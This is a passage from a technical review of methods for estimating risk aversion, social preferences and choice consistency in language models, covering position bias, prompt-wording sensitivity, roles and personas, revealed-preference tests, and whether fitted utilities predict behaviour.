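(2.2 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.4

Averaging the choices themselves works less well. At temperature 1, this model picks X 90 per cent of the time when X comes first and 35 per cent when it comes second, an average of 63 per cent. Without the order bias, it would pick X 69 per cent of the time, so a fit to the averages would understate the scale parameter κ. Buchanan and Foster include an intercept in the likelihood for proprietary models, which solves this if the bias is the same on every menu.

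A model's bias towards the first or second option often varies from menu to menu. Qwen 3 8B favoured the first option by 0.30 logits on the D-optimal menus and the second by 0.97 on the random ones. Qwen 3 14B favoured the first by 1.38 logits on average on the D-optimal menus, but when both options were the same portfolio it put more than 99.9 per cent of its probability on one label, which implies an average gap of at least 7.7 logits. A test with identical options can therefore greatly overstate the bias on ordinary menus. The half-difference still removes a bias that varies between menus, as long as the bias is the same in both orders of each menu.

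Mirroring can't distinguish a bias toward the first position from a bias toward the letter A, because the first option is always labelled A. Buchanan and Foster also tried randomly chosen tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference, which suggests that position matters more than the label. For long lists, two orders are not enough. *Style over Story* (2025), a study of which narrative features models prefer, shuffled its 200 items on every run.

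Buchanan and Foster measured how often position decides a choice by counting the menus on which a model picked the same slot in both orders. They showed each of seven open-weight models 180 pairs of each kind described below. When one portfolio dominated the other, position decided none of the 1,260 choices. When more return came with more risk, it decided 14 per cent overall, ranging from 4 per cent for Gemma 4 to 20 per cent for Qwen 3 8B. On menus designed as near-ties, it decided 42 per cent overall and 59 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B.

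The pattern follows from the arithmetic above, because the order of the options decides the choice whenever the position bias is larger than the preference. After correction, the average gap was 6.1 logits on the dominated menus, 4.2 on the trade-offs and 1.8 on the near-ties. The portfolios in Buchanan and Foster's 14 per cent differed, so the order of the options determined which one the model bought. This contradicts the statement in their main results that the bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the two portfolios are identical. In sampled data, the near-ties also carry the most information about risk aversion, so a study that skips the mirrored menus loses accuracy on the menus that matter most for its estimate.

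Asking four of the models to reason in writing first did not remove the bias. The last two columns of the table give the bias divided by κ, which is the extra annual return, in percentage points, that would affect the model's choice as much as being listed first does. Negative values indicate a bias towards the second option.

| Model | Bias in logits, immediate answer | Bias in logits, after reasoning | Worth in return, immediate answer | Worth in return, after reasoning |
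|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

Reasoning raised κ in all four models, so some growth in the logits was expected, but the bias also grew relative to κ. This may be because the models start their written reasoning with the first option and then give reasons for choosing it. All four are small models prompted to explain their choices, and models trained to reason may behave differently.

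### Neutral rewording

Buchanan and Foster re-estimated risk aversion, β, for the same seven models with two other prompts. The baseline prompt presents "two options for your annual financial portfolio" in full sentences. The compact prompt drops most of the sentences and gives each portfolio one line, such as "A: expected return = 5%; standard deviation = 10%". The third prompt keeps full sentences but replaces some words with synonyms, so the model is "comparing" portfolios and must "select" one. Buchanan and Foster used the same menus with all three prompts and corrected the estimates for position.

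| Model | β, baseline | β, compact | β, synonyms | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | 0.0003 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | 0.0009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | 0.0010 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0014 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0040 |
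| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.00015 | 0.0058 | 0.0045 |

The estimates for Llama 3.1 8B differ by a factor of 60 across prompts. If the standard deviation of a portfolio with a 10 per cent return rose from 30 to 35 per cent, the return needed to compensate would be 13.8 per cent by the baseline estimate, 12.2 by the synonym estimate and 10.0 by the compact estimate. The reported standard errors are 0.0004 or less, so the spread across prompts is at least eleven times what they would suggest.

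R-squared does not show how much the estimate of β depends on the prompt. For Llama, the baseline and compact prompts give the most different values of β, but R-squared is 0.886 under both. It is 0.753 under the synonyms.

Under the compact prompt, Llama reacted weakly to return and hardly at all to risk. The estimate looks like risk neutrality, but κ was only 0.020. If one portfolio offered 16 points more return than another at the same standard deviation, Llama would choose it only about 58 per cent of the time.

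Gemma 4's estimates vary much less, from 0.0044 to 0.0050. It also has the highest κ of the seven models, while Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B have the lowest. This would make sense if rewording changes the fitted slopes by roughly similar amounts in every model, because the same change moves β further when κ is small. Seven models are too few to establish the pattern, but a low κ is a reason to test more wordings.

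The prompt also changes comparisons between models. The nearly fourfold difference in β between Ministral and Qwen 3 8B shrinks to a factor of 1.3 under the compact prompt and 1.2 under the synonyms. Llama 3.1 8B is the second most risk-averse of the seven models under the baseline prompt, the least risk-averse under the compact prompt and the most risk-averse under the synonyms. The rank correlation is 0.14 between the baseline and compact orderings and about zero between the compact and synonym orderings.

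Model rankings on ordinary benchmarks can also change with the wording of the prompt. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites work by Mizrahi and colleagues in which 15 of 25 benchmark tasks had at least one pair of paraphrases of the prompt that produced roughly opposite rankings of the models.

Other comparisons have changed less with the prompt. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) contrasts the risky choices of reasoning models with those of conversational ones. The contrast remained in eight models when the prompt opened with "Here are" or "Please consider" instead of "You will be provided with", but this is a mild test because only the opening words changed. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that the order of models by risk attitude was much the same across drone navigation, clinical triage and financial allocation, although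 the thresholds at which they acted differed between tasks.

### An interval that includes the wording

A standard error from one prompt leaves out the variation between prompts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) relates a similar mistake, taking one generation as representative of a prompt, to what psychologists call the fixed-effect fallacy. A psychologist who tests memory with 20 words and wants to generalize to all words has to count the choice of words as a source of error. Likewise, a researcher who wants to generalize about a language model has to count the choice of prompt wording as a source of error.

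A hierarchical model does this by treating the wordings as a random sample. The estimate from wording p is

estimate = B + dₚ + eₚ

where B is the language model's average β over all wordings of this kind, dₚ is the shift that wording p causes, and eₚ is the estimation error within that wording. If D is the standard deviation of the shifts, the variance of the estimates should equal D² plus the average squared standard error. For Llama 3.1 8B the total is 0.0045² and the average squared standard error is about 0.0002², so more than 99 per cent of the variance comes from the wording.

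With three wordings, the standard error of B is 0.0045/√3 = 0.0026. The 95 per cent interval extends 4.30 standard errors either side of B, instead of the usual 1.96, because three values give only a rough estimate of D.

| Model | 95% interval, baseline prompt only | 95% interval, average over wordings | 95% interval, one new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0083 to 0.0099 | −0.006 to 0.016 | −0.018 to 0.028 |
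| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0044 to 0.0046 | 0.0038 to 0.0054 | 0.0031 to 0.0062 |

The intervals in the last column are wider because they include the shift from an untried wording, so they are the ones to use for predicting how a model will behave under an unfamiliar prompt. Gemma 4 is clearly risk averse on any of these intervals. For Llama, the sign of β is uncertain once wording counts as a source of error. Using ten wordings with the same spread would reduce the margin for Llama's average from 0.011 to 0.003.

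The average β across wordings depends on whether the ratio is taken before or after averaging. Averaging the three values of β gives 0.0050 for Llama. Averaging each of the two regression slopes and then taking their ratio gives 0.0059, because wordings that produce a higher κ then count for more. Averaging the slopes is safer when κ is close to zero under some wordings, since a single unstable ratio can't then dominate the result.

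All this assumes that the wordings are interchangeable measures of the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires interchangeable variants to have the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. The three portfolio prompts come close to meeting that standard, but a prompt that asks for advice does not, and including it in the average would mix two quantities. Buchanan and Foster also wrote the three prompts themselves rather than drawing them at random from a larger set. Three people writing one prompt each might have produced a wider spread.

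Averaging over wordings within one design doesn't reduce the effects of other design choices, such as temperature and scoring method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* therefore recommends reporting those effects separately. *GYROval* states that its intervals cover variation from the sampling of questions but not from the wording. A study of β that did the same would still mislead a careless reader, but it would make clear whether its standard error covers variation across menus or across prompts.

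### Role and setting

Changing a model's role from adviser to player can affect its choices even more than rewording the prompt does. Cook and colleagues described the dictator game in three ways. They asked the model to help Player A decide how much of a pot to offer, told it that it was Player A, or wrote in the first person, with the pot to be divided "between us". They regressed the offers on the type of prompt, the size of the pot and whether they had asked for a rationale. The table gives the fitted offers when no rationale was requested, leaving out the negligible effect of pot size.

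| Model | Adviser | Player A | First person | Adjusted R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% | 0.89 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% | 0.34 |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% | 0.15 |

Three models' offers rose by more than 40 points when the prompt cast them as Player A instead of as an adviser. The regression contains only features of the prompt, so a high R-squared is undesirable. Llama 4 Scout's R-squared is 0.90, which means that the prompt accounts for 90% of the variance in its generosity. OLMo 2 has the lowest R-squared in the table and the most stable offers.

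However, the jump from adviser to player does not isolate the effect of the role, because only the adviser prompt ends with a reminder that Player A wants as many points as possible. Given that goal, the best advice is to offer nothing, so the models that advised offering almost nothing may have been following the reminder. Phi 4 and OLMo 2 still advised giving away half, which looks more like a default to equal splits than reasoning about Player A's interests.

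The two prompts in which the model plays for itself allow a fairer comparison, since neither states a goal. Mistral Small 3.1 offered 44 per cent as Player A but 16 per cent in the first person, where the other player was the user. Llama 4 Maverick instead offered more when the other player was the user. The Fehr–Schmidt function depends only on payoffs, so it cannot explain either difference. Mistral Small 3.1's near-half offers as Player A suggest a guilt parameter of about 0.5 or above, while its first-person offers suggest one below 0.5.

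Cook and colleagues also disguised the game. In one version, a currency trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount and receives the full market price if the buyer refuses. The trader's payoffs match the dictator's, but offers from both Llama 4 models fell to zero. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the disguise leading the models away from what they had learned about dictator games. But the disguise also removes most of the reason to share. Someone who would split a windfall with a stranger has no obvious duty to undercharge a bank, so a chooser with stable values could share money in the original game and offer no discount in this one, as the Llama 4 models did.

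A change in the prompt's language is harder to classify, because translation preserves the sums and odds but also gives the model information about who is asking. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) estimated relative risk aversion from simulated survey respondents and found that it changed between English and Chinese prompts. The Chinese prompts produced estimates further from those of the real respondents, even though the respondents' linguistic background was closer to Chinese.

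Some changes to the prompt have little effect. Ross and colleagues altered the fields of the answer format in all three of their games and the order and labels of the options in two. Changing the format significantly affected only GPT 3.5 Turbo's offers in the ultimatum game. Changing the order and labels slightly shifted the choices of GPT 4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B in the waiting game. These results do not necessarily contradict the factor of 60 for Llama 3.1 8B, because Ross and colleagues compared overall patterns of choice, which can stay the same while a ratio of two small slopes changes a lot. They also did not change the description of the game itself.

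### Instructions to adopt a preference

When a prompt names a preference, the useful measurement is how far the model moves towards it. Naming a preference did not reliably shift GPT 4. When Ross and colleagues told it not to be risk averse, its value function for losses curved in the opposite direction from what they expected. Asking it to reason step by step did not make it noticeably more rational. A single worked example had more effect, and the researchers shuffled the sure amounts to check that the model was not just copying the example.

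Later studies used fuller instructions and got clearer results. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), prompts that called for caution lowered models' risk-taking scores to the low 20s, and prompts that called for aggression produced scores from 30 to 45. Each prompt had five variants, so the gap between the groups can be compared with the spread within them. The groups were less distinct for reasoning models. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses a scale of seven system prompts, from an "absolute and unconditional preference for certainty" to an equally absolute preference for the highest possible upside. Each prompt also includes a decision rule and the conditions under which it overrides other considerations. A graded scale allows a stricter test than a single instruction, because the estimated parameter should move in the right direction at every step.

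A persona is a vaguer instruction, and its effect varies widely between models. Cook and colleagues gave models 60 fictional biographies before the dictator game. Gemma 3 offered nothing without a persona but usually offered something when given one. The choice of biography explained 65 per cent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6 per cent in every other model's. Moving the same biography between the system message and the user's message changed Gemma 3's average offer by about 18 percentage points of the pot, so the effect of even a deliberate instruction can depend on a detail that should not matter.

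Wang and colleagues found that a persona's occupation changed behaviour in economic games in 48 per cent of comparisons, compared with 26 per cent for other personal details. In separate budget tasks, personas had no significant effect on how consistent the choices were in any of 112 comparisons. High consistency within a prompt is therefore no evidence that a model would show the same preferences without the persona.

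### The comparison with people

Human choices also depend on framing, and economists still estimate parameters for people, so dependence on context does not by itself rule out preferences. Cook and colleagues cite experiments in which people shared less as social distance grew, and the models in their disguised games did the same. Buchanan and Foster cite evidence that people's attitudes to risk differ between areas of life.

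This reply works well for changes of role and setting. A model that shares with a stranger and drives a hard bargain with a bank is behaving as many people would, so the estimate should be reported with its setting. The reply is much weaker for changes of layout or the use of synonyms. Buchanan and Foster did not test their three prompts on people, so no one knows how much human estimates would have changed. But a shift from clear risk aversion to almost none would be hard to defend as sensible, whether a person or a model made the choices.

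Where people are as sensitive to wording as language models are, a human parameter estimated from one questionnaire needs a wider interval, just as a model's parameter estimated from one prompt does. The problem is easier to fix with language models. A person who has answered 680 questions about portfolios can't forget them before seeing the reworded version, but a model can answer the same questions under 50 wordings, each in a fresh session. A company that always uses one fixed prompt needs only the estimate for that prompt, provided its users can't add their own text.

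## Whether one stable preference lies behind the choices

If a model prefers portfolio A to B, B to C, and C to A, no utility function can represent its preferences, but a logit regression on those choices would still return a value for risk aversion, β. Economists look for such contradictions with tests that don't assume a particular utility function. If a model fails these tests badly, the researcher has no single utility function to estimate. Even a model that passes may follow a different utility function in the next task.

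### Contradictions between choices

Buchanan and Foster ran several of these tests on all twelve of their models. The easiest is dominance. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than another, every model preferred it on every pair. A model that compared only the returns would also pass this test.

To test transitivity, each model was offered three portfolios, two at a time. If it preferred A to B and B to C, it passed if it also preferred A to C. A model that chose at random in the last comparison would pass half the time. Scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for four of the models. Failures can cost money, since an owner of A who prefers C to A, B to C and A to B would pay a small fee for each swap and end up with A again. Haiku's low score may partly be noise, because its preferences were inferred from 25 sampled answers per menu, and chance can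 reverse the apparent preference when a model is nearly indifferent.

Continuity means that preferences change without jumps. If a model prefers one portfolio to B and B to another, then moving in small steps from the worse portfolio to the better one should reach a point where the model is indifferent between that step's portfolio and B. All twelve models scored 1.000, but the test could hardly have caught a jump, because Buchanan and Foster checked only that B won at some steps and lost at others. A model that switched from almost always choosing B to almost never choosing it between two neighbouring steps would pass.

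Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the condition that the models failed. It requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same when the menu gains a third portfolio, C, that is worse than both. If the log odds shift by D, the index is

2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

which is 1 when nothing changes. Average scores ran from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. These scores are hard to compare across models because D is measured in logits, and a model with a high scale parameter κ has larger logit gaps to begin with. The next table converts each open-weight model's average index back into a shift in log odds, then divides by κ to express the shift as percentage points of annual return. (The conversion treats every shift as equally large, so it somewhat understates the average.)

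| Model | Transitivity | Independence | Shift in log odds | Shift in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.122 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.322 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.327 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.2 | 4.1 |

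Gemma 4 has the worst index but the smallest shift in economic terms, while Llama 3.1 8B has the best index but the second-largest shift. Llama looks stable mainly because its logits change little in response to anything in the menu.

Results from three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, all trained towards the same β, support the same conclusion. The index fell from 0.948 with κ at 1 to 0.857 with κ at 2 and 0.496 with κ at 4. Scale can't account for all of this fall, because the index with κ at 4 would have been about 0.80 if the third portfolio had been worth the same amount of return at every scale.

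The consistency scores also depend on the wording. Replacing some words with synonyms lowered Qwen 3 8B's transitivity from 0.957 to 0.901 and raised Qwen 3 14B's independence from 0.32 to 0.48.

### What a failure of independence does to a logit estimate

In a logit model, the odds of choosing option A over option B depend only on the utilities of A and B. The same is true of sampling within one prompt, since the odds of two tokens depend only on their logits. But adding a third option C changes the prompt, so the model computes new logits for A and B.

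When a third portfolio is added to a menu, the effect on the estimates depends on the direction in which the logit gaps shift. The two menus used earlier had gaps of 2.13 and −1.07, where a positive gap favours the riskier portfolio, and gave a κ of 0.4 and a β of 0.0040. If the third portfolio halves both gaps, κ falls to 0.2 and β doesn't change. If it moves both gaps by 0.5 towards the safer portfolio, κ falls only to 0.35 but β rises to 0.0056. The independence index measures the size of a shift but not its direction, so it doesn't show whether a model becomes less decisive or more cautious on longer menus.

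Buchanan and Foster estimated β from two-option menus. The failure of independence doesn't bias their estimates as descriptions of two-option choices, but it makes them unreliable for predicting how an adviser picks one fund from ten. Researchers who fit a softmax rule to longer menus, as Cook and colleagues did with offers in the dictator game, rely on independence directly.

Training can reduce the problem, but it can also make choices less transitive. For a target β of 0.0045, adding penalties for unstable odds raised the independence index from 0.587 to 0.800. Transitivity fell from 0.999 to 0.958, with cycles in five of 120 triads.

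### Contradictions between budgets

When a model divides a budget between two goods, economists use the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) to test whether one stable preference could explain its choices. A bundle is revealed preferred to another if the chooser bought it when the other was affordable. Choices violate GARP if a chain of these preferences leads back to its first bundle and at least one purchase in the chain cost more than the bundle passed over. A well-behaved utility function can account for a set of purchases if and only if they satisfy GARP, a result known as Afriat's theorem and set out in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025).

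Suppose meat costs $1 a unit and tomatoes $2, and a chooser with $100 buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. The prices then swap, and the chooser, again with $100, buys 40 units of meat and 20 of tomatoes. Each bundle would have cost only $80 when the chooser bought the other, so each is revealed preferred to the other. No utility function that increases with both goods can explain both choices.

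The critical cost efficiency index measures how severe the contradiction is. A bundle counts as revealed preferred only if the alternative cost no more than a fraction e of the money spent, and the index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. Here it is 0.80, as if the chooser had wasted a fifth of the budget. Removing any one comparison breaks a chain of contradictory choices, however long, so the index for a chain is set by the comparison in which the alternative cost the largest share of the money spent. If one bundle had cost $80 and the other $95, each out of a $100 budget, the index would be 0.95.

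Chen and colleagues computed this index in 2023 and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than their human subjects. This shows consistency only within one presentation of the task, since the model's choices became far less consistent when the researchers stated the prices the other way round. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can equal 1 even when GARP is violated. This can happen when a rejected bundle cost exactly the whole budget, because the smallest reduction in e then removes that link from the chain.

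### Improving one of the options

Mazeika and colleagues made the strongest case for coherence. They drew sets of three at random from their 500 described outcomes and found that the largest models' preferences formed a cycle in less than 1 per cent of the sets, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. They concluded that language models have value systems that emerge with scale.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) applied a harder test to a subset of the same outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. For each outcome, they took one valued property and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions, making a seven-rung ladder. They excluded outcomes that could be improved only by increasing a quantity, so that a higher rung is better in kind, not just greater in amount. After an audit, 100 ladders remained. They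 compared each rung with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times each.

A coherent model should choose the ladder outcome at least as often at each higher rung. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-point curves never dipped. The models could still identify the better rung, picking the higher one in 97.3 per cent of direct comparisons between two rungs of the same ladder. Larger models were not reliably more coherent. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1 per cent and the full GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 per cent. Turning reasoning on raised these scores to 74.3 and 58.6 per cent, respectively.

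The 59.5 per cent pass rate is less bad than it sounds, because a curve has six steps and a single dip fails it. If steps failed independently, about 92 per cent of them would have gone the right way. The measure also rewards insensitivity, since a flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent with reasoning on, but Ajayi and colleagues describe its curves as notably flat on average. At the other extreme, GLM-4.5 Base scored 10.1 per cent although its curves lay very close to a steadily rising line. They scored that model from its token probabilities, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure.

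The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 usually differ a great deal in utility, whereas neighbouring rungs on a ladder are close together. People's intransitive choices are also concentrated among options of nearly equal value. A model can therefore rank very different outcomes reliably even if its ranking of similar ones is unreliable. But a model that was equally imprecise on every subject would not produce the differences found between subjects. With reasoning on, the pass rate ranged from 39 per cent for ladders about personal freedom to 89 per cent for ladders about life and species.

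### One dollar value for each item

Some software builds a utility function for a user from a language model's estimates of what that user would pay for things. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether any such function could fit a model's answers. They gave each model a description of a user's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms in two ways. In an item query, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. In an offer-pair query, they named two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between the two.

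If one stable preference lies behind a model's answers, two ways of asking about the same flights should give consistent results. Suppose a model reports that the user would pay up to $400 for a flight listed at $360, and up to $300 for one listed at $220. The first flight is worth $40 more than its price and the second $80 more, so the second could cost $40 more before the user stopped preferring it. If the model is then asked what change in the second flight's price would make the two equally attractive, and replies that it must become $20 cheaper, the two methods lead to different recommendations.

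The test lets each item have any dollar value and assumes only that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price. For five of the six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, no set of values fitted the average answers in any of nine groups of questions. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the test rejected a common set of values in four groups. This doesn't make Qwen the most consistent model, because with 15 answers per question the test is less likely to reject a common set of values when answers are noisier, and Qwen also had the largest average misfit for hotels, at 45 per cent of the typical price.

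The best-fitting values missed by 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. Most disagreements left the preferred offer unchanged. In 2 to 13 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the item queries and to the offer-pair query clearly favoured opposite offers. People's stated willingness to pay also changes with the question, and Ford and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Since the models were judging for a described user, the failure may come from how they predict someone else's valuations rather than from any preference of their own.

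### From elicitation tasks to games

A consistent set of answers can still be specific to one kind of task. Abels and colleagues tested this by estimating the same preferences twice, from standard elicitation tasks and from play in games. They used Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The utility function, with its symbols changed here, is

U = [m((1 − a)X + aY) − h|X − Y| + gN] / 10

where X is the model's earnings, Y is the other player's and N is an environmental outcome. The weight m is on money, a is the share of that weight given to the other player (altruism), h is the dislike of a gap in earnings, and g is the weight on the environment. A negative h means a liking for inequality. The weights must satisfy m + |h| + g = 1, because otherwise doubling them all would have the same effect as making the choices more decisive.

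A player who contributes little to a common fund may not care about the other player, or may not think ahead to later rounds. If the fitted model leaves out planning, its estimates blame everything on preferences. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate five behavioural parameters together with the weights. Three of them are a scale parameter, a discount factor for later rounds and a tendency to repeat the previous action. The other two are the probability ω of looking only one round ahead and the probability ε of choosing at random. With 11 possible actions, the chance of a given one is

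P = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full + ωP_one] + ε/11

where P_full assumes planning to the end of the game and P_one assumes planning for the current round. If P_full is 0.6, P_one is 0.1, ω is 0.2 and ε is 0.11, the model takes that action 45.5 per cent of the time. Bayesian estimation then carries the uncertainty about planning over into the uncertainty about the weights.

The three games are social dilemmas. The model plays with one scripted partner, and the prompt includes the partner's rule. The games last one to five rounds, and the model has 10 tokens to use in each.

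- In the public goods game, a contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but benefits the partner, and the two returns add up to more than one.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, the players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the players draw on a shared stock that regrows but collapses if they take too much.

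For each game, the researchers generated 500 scenarios and played 100 of them ten times each. The elicitation battery had ten established tasks, such as dividing money between oneself and another person, and five new ones. The researchers wrote 24 persona profiles, each describing different priorities, and added a control condition with no persona.

The control condition shows the models' defaults most clearly. In the elicitation tasks, all three models weighted the other player's money about as heavily as their own, but altruism was close to zero in every game. The weight on the environment was also much lower in the games, while inequality mattered little in either setting.

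That difference in altruism is large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.5 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, and ignore the other two weights. Contributing raises utility if 0.8a exceeds 0.5(1 − a), which happens when a is above about 0.38. A chooser with a = 0.5 would contribute everything, and one with a = 0 would contribute nothing.

In the final round of all three games, all three models earned more for themselves than the elicitation estimates predicted. Poor planning can't explain this gap, because the final round leaves nothing to plan for. The task description might, since a game with a partner and a running score may prompt a model to play to win, while a question about dividing money may prompt it to be fair. Abels and colleagues used one wording for each game, so they couldn't test this.

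When models were given personas, the estimated weights broadly followed the instructions. Intended and estimated weights correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the elicitation tasks. However, the estimates in the games barely distinguished intended money weights of one third and one half, which came out at 0.47 and 0.48 on average. A persona that cared only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

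The researchers then used the parameters from one game to predict choices in another without refitting. They compared these predictions with those of a perfect planner that followed the persona's intended priorities. The transferred parameters were usually at least as accurate as the planner, and they were more accurate in every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma. For the weights on money and the environment, elicited values matched a game's estimates less closely than another game's estimates did, but elicited altruism matched well for Gemma and Qwen.

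The parameters do transfer between games, but this is limited evidence of a stable preference. The perfect planner almost never makes mistakes, so a behavioural model that allows for mistakes can easily beat it. Both games also used the same persona instructions, so the transfer may show that the language model interprets an instruction consistently rather than that it has a stable preference of its own. That consistency is still useful to anyone deploying the model with such an instruction. The near-zero altruism in all three games without a persona is better evidence of a default preference, but the results of the elicitation tasks contradict it.

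### Preferred outcomes as incentives

People usually work harder for a reward they want more. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or enacting different policies, and fitted a utility to each outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices.

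The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imagined competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a stated outcome if the entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

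| What differed between the prompts | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome, against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95 per cent interval for the high-utility outcomes runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so any effect is small. The results for appeals to effort show that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. The results for harmful outcomes show that the models took the stated consequences into account. A wider gap in utility made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing an essay. The models produced no better work for the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than for a competition with nothing at stake.

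Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities are not desires that motivate the models. The result fits that reading, but it also fits an assistant trained to do the same quality of work for every acceptable cause. A conscientious translator might prefer one charity to another and translate equally well for both. The experiment rules out inferring extra effort from a high utility. Other behaviour may follow preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Advice and refusals are choices between options, so they resemble the elicitation task far more than writing an essay does.

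### Recognition of famous experiments

A model's answers could also be consistent because its training data described the experiment. The model might reproduce the answers people gave or the ones a textbook recommends. Either set would be orderly enough for a researcher to fit a parameter, but that parameter could describe the literature rather than a stable preference.

Rewording a famous task only partly reduces the risk that a model answers from memory. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that paraphrasing prevents a model from relying on verbatim memory, but that detecting more diffuse memory requires new material. The paper studies benchmark questions rather than economic experiments, but the same distinction applies here. Searching the web for copies of a task is not enough either. For science and mathematics questions, such a search gave a contamination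 rate of 18.1 per cent, while tests of the models' behaviour found signs of memorization for 55.9 per cent.

Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tanas, so a model could not have learned to favour one from published experiments. In one condition, the prompt reported that people preferred 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits. Anyone would prefer the larger amount, so the report doesn't show which currency people like. A model that favours the Tanas after reading it is copying the reported choice without accounting for the amounts.

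Simply repeating published results doesn't explain the main estimates in this field. Models that repeated Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 results would show a loss aversion of about 2.25, but the studies with the most mixed gambles found values close to 1. Buchanan and Foster's grid of portfolios is also not a famous experiment with a known answer for each pair. It is harder to rule out that models identify any tidy gamble as a test of rationality and calculate its expected value, which would produce the near-perfect risk neutrality of the newest systems.

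Familiarity with the tasks might also explain part of the gap that Abels and colleagues found, if the models had learned the socially approved answers to established questions about sharing. Their battery allows a check, because its five new instruments have no published results. If altruism and environmental concern were just as high on the new instruments as on the old ones, familiarity would be an unlikely cause of the gap.

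### Whether to call them preferences

The argument for the word "preference" relies on its meaning in economics, where a preference is whatever ranking accounts for a set of choices and need not involve a feeling. The portfolio results fit that definition. The models never chose a dominated portfolio over a better one, seldom contradicted themselves across separate sessions, and differed from one another in their attitudes to risk when given the same prompt. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites similar evidence from Seror (2024), who found moral choices consistent with an approximately stable utility function.

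Critics answer that such a ranking is easy to produce. Ajayi and colleagues cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs for the point that a utility function can nearly always be fitted to a fixed set of choices, so the test is whether it extends to new ones. The instruments are credible for people because the scores predict what people do when money is at stake. The elicited weights in the study by Abels and colleagues failed a comparable test. A dominated third portfolio can change the strength of a preference, and the utilities that Zhou and Ackerman fitted had no detectable effect on effort. On this view, β summarises how a model responded to some menus.

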